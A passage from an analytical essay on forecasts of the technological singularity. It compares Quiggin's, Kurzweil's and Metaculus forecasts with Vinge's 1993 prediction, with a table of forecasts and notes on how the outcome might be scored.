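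The economist John Quiggin was at the other extreme. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) republished on 19 October his 2005 review of Kurzweil, which he found had anticipated nearly all the claims now in circulation. His subtitle compared superhuman AI to fusion power, always "20 years away". The joke has some force as a criticism of the field as a whole, but as a forecast it would put superhuman AI in about 2046, a year after Kurzweil's predicted date for the Singularity.

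Much of this disagreement comes from the events people chose to forecast.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users (October 2025) | An AI passes the test in the Kapor and Kurzweil wager before 2030 | 85% |
| Metaculus users (October 2025) | An AI passes a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test | May 2029 |
| Metaculus users (October 2025) | Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 | 96% |
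| Kurzweil (September 2026) | Human-level AI, then a merger of people and machines | 2029, 2045 |
| Quiggin (October 2026) | Superhuman AI | "20 years away" |

Forecasts for the two Turing tests already differ. The median date for the harder test was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That median implies only a little more than an even chance of a pass before 2030, so the forecasters apparently considered the wager's test easier, or the two questions attracted different people.

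None of these is Vinge's event. His event requires greater-than-human intelligence, which a machine doesn't need to pass for an ordinary person. Someone could consistently assign a probability of 0.85 to Kurzweil winning his bet and 0.3 to Vinge's event happening within his window. Kurzweil's merger is the nearest match, since Vinge counted a very close link between people and computers as one of his four routes, but Kurzweil dates it fifteen years after Vinge's window closes.

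Test scores won't settle whether the forecast has come true either. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he didn't consider that a singularity. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is qualitatively better than a human one. A system that does in an hour what takes an expert a month might be only weakly superhuman. Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow, but he didn't say which kind his forecast required.

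The development closest to Good's explosion is that AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, which worried Amodei in September. But this is compatible with all three columns of the table that illustrated Hanson's objection. To find out which column is right, researchers would need to measure both how much of the work the machines do and how much harder each improvement is than the last.

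A committee will judge the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. Vinge died in 2024 without naming anyone to judge his forecast, so on the first day of 2031 people may still disagree about whether it came true, for a score of 0.01, or failed, for a score of 0.81.
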